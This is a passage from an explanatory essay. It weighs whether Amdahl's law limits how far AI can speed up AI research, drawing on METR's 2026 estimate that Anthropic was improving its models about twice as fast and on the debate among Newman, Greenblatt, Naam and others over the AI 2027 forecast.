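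Neither step of his calculation contains a cap like Amdahl's. The formula for research has an elasticity of 1, so more labour always helps, though he trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The second step adds the progress from research to the progress from training compute. If research became ten times as fast, overall progress would become seven times as fast, because the third that comes from training compute would continue at its old rate. With the same shares, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of 2.5x and a cap of 3x. But Amdahl's formula adds up the time taken by steps that a job requires, and an AI company can improve its models through better algorithms without waiting for a matching increase in training compute.

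### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR had a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how fast the company's research was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also saw measures of progress in separate stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup and its forecasts for a future model, according to the report's description in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

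The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, the 1.9x would partly reflect a starting point that was too low, which makes later progress look faster. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer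 to 1.3x or 3x.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, so the benchmark figure is only the part of the case that METR could publish. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

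Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one indicator in that version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such acceleration. The agreement between the two estimates suggests the arithmetic is sound, but both rely on Anthropic's data.

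### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

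Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their computing power for experiments to match. Allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 percent of their joint effect, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, however, and does not establish how much experiment compute the company actually added.

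Whether METR's result counts against Amdahl's law depends on whether experiment compute sped up too. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if compute were a strict bottleneck and kept growing at its old rate, faster researchers would have made little difference. Yet progress roughly doubled, which in Davidson's view rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also sped up, the result could be consistent with a strict bottleneck, since both inputs would have grown together.

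How much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become also depends on whether experiment compute grew along with labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling of overall progress. Since training compute supplies part of that progress, research itself must be going about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has sped up, the labour acceleration must be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the figure of about 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report. But if experiment compute had grown in step with labour, a labour acceleration of two to three times would have been enough at the start.

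Even the lowest of these figures exceeds what some informed outsiders expected. Greenblatt, for example, predicted that AI would speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered. The finding is also compatible with a fairly low cap on the speedup. For example, if a step that AI cannot speed up took 10 percent of the time before AI, the speedup is limited to 10x. Once the whole process goes twice as fast, that step takes 20 percent of the time, which would not yet stand out. The company would notice it mainly at 5x, when the step took half the time. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model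 training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### Traces of both laws

The clearest case of Amdahl's law at Anthropic is code review. People could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it, and Anthropic describes the resulting delay as a signature of Amdahl's law. Staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. A commenter on Kwa's note described a similar limit in product work, where a team can try more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

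The overall figures also seem to fit Amdahl's law, but the match depends on misapplying the formula. If coding took half of researchers' time and became 45 times faster, the formula would give a speedup of 1.96x, almost exactly what METR measured. But under those assumptions, code output could only about double, not rise 45-fold. And METR measured the progress of a whole company, which also depends on computing power, whereas the formula would describe how researchers spend their week.

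Gustafson's law fits work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Dividing those four years by the time the work took with Claude would give a very large scaled speedup. But Anthropic had long left such clean-up work undone, so it evidently did not think the result was worth four years of an engineer's time.

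Other changes at Anthropic fall outside both laws because they alter the slow steps. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A company that reviews code with AI no longer has the fixed amount of human checking that Amdahl's formula assumes.

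AI may also save researchers from bad experiments. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had set off in an unproductive direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. On this evidence, the AI of early 2026 was useful as a second opinion, but always following its advice would have made many good decisions worse.

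### Why laboratories are different

AI is unusually well suited to AI research because the experiments are programs. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude can rewrite the code, run it and see how much faster it is after every attempt, while a biologist who changes an experiment on mice may wait months for a result.

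METR's measurement has the same bias. It covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely the scores track broader abilities. Much laboratory work involves deciding what a messy result means, which such benchmarks hardly test.

AI companies can also buy more of what limits their research. Compute at Anthropic is tripling every year, according to Kwa. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling experiment compute makes research 1.6 times as fast even if people work no faster. Few hospitals could triple the number of patients in their trials every year. A better AI model can also help build the next one, whereas a better psoriasis drug doesn't speed up the next trial.

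In November 2026, 金融界 reports, Anthropic announced a laboratory result: its researchers, with Claude's help, had determined the structure of vaults (large, hollow protein particles) built inside prokaryotic cells, such as bacteria. They also cut the time needed to purify the particles from about three days to 90 minutes. That is a speedup of almost 50x on a step at the laboratory bench, where AI is expected to help least. The effect on a whole project depends on how long the other steps take. A 60-day project that purifies its particles once would save about three days, a speedup of 1.05x. If the 60 days included ten purifications, one after another, the project would finish in about half the time.

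## The dispute over speedups of a hundredfold and more

METR's estimate of 1.9x is far below the speedups in the AI 2027 scenario of April 2025, in which AI eventually makes AI R&D 2,000 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. The scenario set off the most extensive public argument so far about whether Amdahl's law rules out such speedups.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each one, they estimated how many times faster AI would make AI R&D once a company got there, and how long people would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI or more training compute. The table gives their median estimates, which Newman collected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The fourth column follows from Amdahl's formula.

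| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speedup of AI R&D | Most work that can go unaccelerated | Years to the next milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | 5x | 20% | 3.4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25x | 4% | 19 |
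| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250x | 0.4% | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 2,000x | 0.05% | – |

For an overall speedup of 2,000x, work that AI does not accelerate can make up at most 1/2,000 of the original total, or 0.05 percent. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is one hour a year.

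By these estimates, people would need about 117 years to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. If each stage ran at the speedup of the milestone it starts from, the three stages would take about eight, nine and five months, or 1.8 years in total. The 2,000x speedup applies only after superintelligence exists, so it doesn't affect this total.

Much of the forecast is guesswork. The 95-year figure, for example, rests on Lifland's guess that the last stage needs 1.5 times as many doublings of total research effort as the stage before it. The forecasters had a survey from late 2024 on the speedup AI was already providing, with a median of 1.15x, but only four researchers answered it.

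### Newman's objection

Newman objected that such speedups require nearly every detail of AI R&D to go faster. He wrote that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system only twice as fast, so a forecast of 2,000x is "pricing to perfection".

He later gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but helps little with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so the speedup can be at most 100x.

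A general rule covers any such mixture. If the activities follow one another, the total speedup is the weighted harmonic mean of the speedups of the parts:

total speedup = 1 / (w₁/g₁ + w₂/g₂ + w₃/g₃ + …)

Here w is an activity's share of the original time and g is the factor by which it gets faster. Amdahl's formula is the case with two activities, one of which has g = 1.

The smallest speedups count most in a harmonic mean. Suppose Newman's 150 activities take 79 percent of the time and go 10,000 times faster, the 40 take 20 percent and go 100 times faster, and the last ten take 1 percent and go no faster. The true overall speedup is the harmonic mean, 83x, while an ordinary weighted average would give about 7,900x.

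A commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI instead, if people are especially slow at one crucial activity. In the commenter's example, people need a year for each of 199 tasks and 100 years for one more. An AI that is half as fast at some of the 199 tasks but 100 times as fast at the long one would finish in two years, while people would take 100. The example works only if all the tasks run at the same time. If they were done one after another, people would need 299 years, and an AI that was half as fast at all 199 would need 399. Newman replied that no single activity holds up AI R&D to that extent.

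A cap of 100x would also lengthen the forecast's path from superhuman coder to superintelligence by only 0.6 years, from 1.8 to 2.4, because only the last stage goes faster than that. A cap of 25x would lengthen the path to 5.2 years, 10x to 12 years and 5x to 23 years. To turn the forecast's two years into decades, someone would have to show that AI will leave about a fifth of the work unaccelerated, which is a much stronger claim than Newman's 1 percent.

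### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt answered in the comments that Newman had misread the milestones. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if its weakest relevant ability is good enough, so an AI that helped little with ten necessary activities would not have reached the milestone. One of the forecasters allowed that the AI could be worse than people at a few activities, provided that it did the best researcher's whole job 30 times faster. By the harmonic rule, activities that went no faster could then take up at most 3.3 percent of the original time.

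He also replied that the AIs would work faster than people. At this milestone, a company could run 30 times as many AI researchers as it has human ones, each working 30 times as fast. Even if the AIs were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, and extra copies did not help, they would finish those activities in a thirtieth of the time. That would shrink the 1 percent to 0.033 percent and raise the cap from 100x to 3,000x.

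The reply is correct, but 3,000x is again a cap, not a forecast. With the shares assumed above, doing the last ten activities 30 times faster raises the total speedup from 83x to about 415x. The 40 activities that go 100 times faster then take up more than four-fifths of the remaining time. To reach a total speedup of 2,000x, AI would have to make them about 2,300 times faster.

Greenblatt's figure also implies a minimum overall speedup, because if every activity goes at least 30 times faster, so does the whole. He noted that by the time AI R&D goes 1,000 times as fast in the forecast, the AIs run at 100 times human speed. Speed alone would then account for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of ten would have to come from more AIs or better work.

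Newman answered that even many very fast AIs might be of little use if they choose experiments badly. Tadepalli makes a similar criticism of models that treat AI research as a quantity of labour. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Greenblatt replied that an AI with such a weakness would not meet the definition, so Newman's real disagreement must be about how long it takes to build one that does. That is a fair reply, but the hard activities still matter, because the milestone now arrives only when AI can do the last of them. A company could also go very fast without an AI that meets the strict definition. If AI accelerated everything except Newman's ten activities, the company could in principle approach 100x, four times the speedup forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

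Greenblatt thinks any objection to the largest speedups has to be about compute. An AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person still waits just as long for an experiment to run. In the harmonic mean, that wait is another activity with g = 1. If it took up 5 percent of the original time, the overall speedup could not exceed 20x, however fast the AI could think.

The way around this would be to learn more from the same compute. Greenblatt thought that much better judgement and flawless implementation might make compute over 100 times more useful. He guessed that the best employee uses compute about ten times as well as the median one, and imagined an AI ahead of the best employee by two such gaps, or 10 × 10. The survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a factor of 3.25 for better selection of experiments, and two gaps of that size would give only about 11x.

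Greenblatt thought that the forecast's speedups were too high and that its estimates of the times without AI were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected somewhat slower progress than the forecast did.

### What Newman withdrew and what he kept

Newman agreed that his argument from Amdahl's law had depended mainly on misunderstanding the milestones. He no longer expected the law to limit progress once AI had reached each of them. But because the milestones required more than he had thought, he also considered raising his estimate of how long AI would take to reach them.

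He kept his doubts about messy tasks, whose results are hard to check. Companies train AI most easily on tasks that a computer can grade, so AI's progress on messy tasks could lag behind. Lifland expects the lag to be short. A coding project that takes a person several months also has few intermediate results that a computer can grade, so an AI that can handle such projects would already have overcome much of the same difficulty. If Lifland is right, the slowest activities will speed up soon after the others, and the harmonic mean will stay low only briefly.

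Newman still doubted that AI could deliver the largest speedups if the supplies of compute, human experts and data that AI cannot generate stayed nearly fixed. Another commenter gave examples from data centres, where technicians have to replace failed chips, lay cables and wait for parts that faster thinking would not bring any sooner.

AI might avoid slow methods altogether. One participant compared AI research to flight, which evolution took millions of years to produce. Engineers built aircraft far heavier than any bird without ever considering methods that slow. AI researchers could likewise run only quick experiments on small models. Newman replied that finding better algorithms is only part of producing a better model, and that what improves one aspect of a small model may leave other important aspects unchanged. This is the earlier disagreement about procedures and tasks, since the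 participant assumed that researchers can do without nearly every slow procedure and Newman doubted it.

### Copies of the best mathematicians

Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment about pure mathematics to separate compute from the other objections, assuming that mathematics needs no compute for experiments. In it, a billion digital copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians run at 1,000 times human speed. Greenblatt expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also consists of many different activities, so if Newman's argument about variety ruled out huge speedups in AI R&D, it would also rule them out in mathematics.

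The harmonic rule supports Greenblatt. If the mathematicians wait only for one another, every activity goes 1,000 times faster, and so does the work as a whole. This result doesn't require the billion copies. Solutions to well-known problems also rose at least seventyfold in 2026, which makes very large speedups in mathematics easier to believe.

But this speedup would shrink greatly if even a small part of the work were not accelerated. If 5 percent of the mathematicians' time had gone to waiting for something that still runs at its old speed, such as a long computer calculation or a referee outside the simulation, the speedup would be just under 20x. AI R&D has many such waits. The thought experiment shows what happens when AI accelerates everything, but not whether AI can do that where experiments take time.

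### A company whose staff are 100 times slower

Another participant asked Newman to imagine an AI company with as much compute as OpenAI but only 300 employees, who think and write code at a hundredth of the usual speed and are only as good as the median American machine learning researcher. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. The participant argued that anyone who accepts this should also expect a large speedup in the opposite case, where the researchers are faster, better and more numerous.

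Under Amdahl's law, the fact that slower thinking would greatly delay a project does not imply that faster thinking would speed it up by a similar factor. Suppose a project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. If thinking takes 100 times as long, the project takes 5,050 days, about 50 times as long as before. If thinking takes a hundredth of the time, the project takes 50.5 days, so it is only about twice as fast. This is because speeding up a necessary step can save at most the time it used to take, while slowing it down can add any amount of time.

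The inference holds if thinking can replace compute easily enough. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights on thinking and compute, a 100-fold change in the speed of thinking changes the speed of progress tenfold in either direction. With an elasticity of 0.83, thinking 100 times more slowly slows progress about 17-fold, but thinking 100 times faster speeds it up only sixfold. The participant had considered this asymmetry but doubted that it was strong. However, a large slowdown is equally likely whether the asymmetry is strong or weak, so it is evidence that thinking matters but almost no evidence of how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of compute.

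Newman found the example helpful but was not persuaded. His intuition came mostly from activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code or analysing data, and the example did not cover those other activities.

### Naam's case for a weak feedback loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam renewed the sceptical case in the autumn of 2026, on different grounds from Newman's. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that every step has diminishing returns, which even AI that did all the research and coding would face. His argument depends on each further improvement taking more work than the last, by a wide enough margin to outweigh the gain in speed, but it doesn't depend on any activity staying slow.

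His most striking figure comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If each doubling of tokens had the same proportional effect, it would increase the number of experiments by only about 7 percent. But experiments also need compute, and a company short of compute could not have run many more even with very useful AI. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments got better.

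In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues that running more agents in parallel can finish many problems faster but adds much less to the difficulty of the problems AI can solve, because the slowest part is a conceptual breakthrough that can't be divided among them. This objection does not apply to Greenblatt's 3,000x speedup, which relies on faster copies rather than more of them. It does count against forecasts that rely on billions of copies to keep the acceleration going.

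*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with data on messy work inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. This supports Newman's suspicion that skill at tidy benchmark tasks poorly predicts skill at the rest of research.

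### Forecasts after METR's report

On a different measure, AI is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which happens five months later in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by this date at less than 4 percent. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

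Both findings can be true if researchers gain a great deal from AI that they still have to direct and correct. But both are weak tests of the largest speedups. By Amdahl's formula, work can speed up 1.7x even if 59 percent of it goes no faster, so today's pace is compatible with a later cap of 2x and with no cap at all.

Cotra goes further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In her picture, it is as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passes outside. The company probably could not have achieved the same gain by hiring more people, however many it hired. As the easy ideas run out, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

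In her calculation, more labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute, so no slowest part in Amdahl's sense caps the speedup. But with fixed compute, the pace of research grows only with the square root of labour, so the labour required rises steeply. Researchers would have to work 625 times as fast to reach AI 2027's 25x speedup, 62,500 times as fast for 250x, and four million times as fast for 2,000x. More experiment compute or a larger weight on labour would lower these requirements.

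Davidson thinks the shortage of compute may not have affected progress yet. He considers the most plausible kind of bottleneck to be one that appears only after some acceleration, and a doubling of progress does not rule that out. He adds that some algorithms may work only at a larger scale of training, in which case a company could not discover them by thinking harder about small models.

### Whether the slow part shrinks fast enough

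Newman described the speedups that AI 2027 requires as both deep (very large for some activities) and broad (spread over nearly all of them). Tadepalli's model similarly separates efficiency, the amount of research AI gets from each unit of compute on the tasks it can do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do. Greater efficiency brings a company closer to Amdahl's cap, and greater capability raises the cap.

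Suppose AI makes 90 percent of a company's work ten times faster, for a total speedup of 5.3x. Extending that tenfold speedup to 99 percent of the work would raise the total to 9.2x, and so would making the original 90 percent a hundred times faster. A company that took the first route could then approach 100x by speeding up the same activities further, while one that took the second could not exceed 10x unless AI took on more activities.

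Davidson and co-authors found in 2026 that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Under Amdahl's formula, the unaccelerated part of the work always caps the overall speedup, but the cap rises as that part shrinks. If 10 percent of the work is unaccelerated today and that share halves every six months, the cap rises from 10x to 160x in two years and to 2,560x in four. The result depends on the share continuing to shrink. If the last 1 percent could never be automated, the cap would stop at 100x, as in Newman's example.

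The time needed to produce each new generation of AI could also remain long. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how AI feeds back into its own development and finds that when research is very fast, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time for each feedback cycle falls rapidly towards zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential without this.

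The last stage of AI 2027 takes less than five months at a 250x speedup. If training a new model still took three months, the company could finish only one generation, which would have to deliver most of what would otherwise have been 95 years of progress. The forecast therefore requires training to become much shorter as well, or AI that can improve substantially without a new training run.

The people in this dispute are closer on the near future than their models suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (November 2026) expected a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil but found that they agreed on a lot. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance at around 20 percent.
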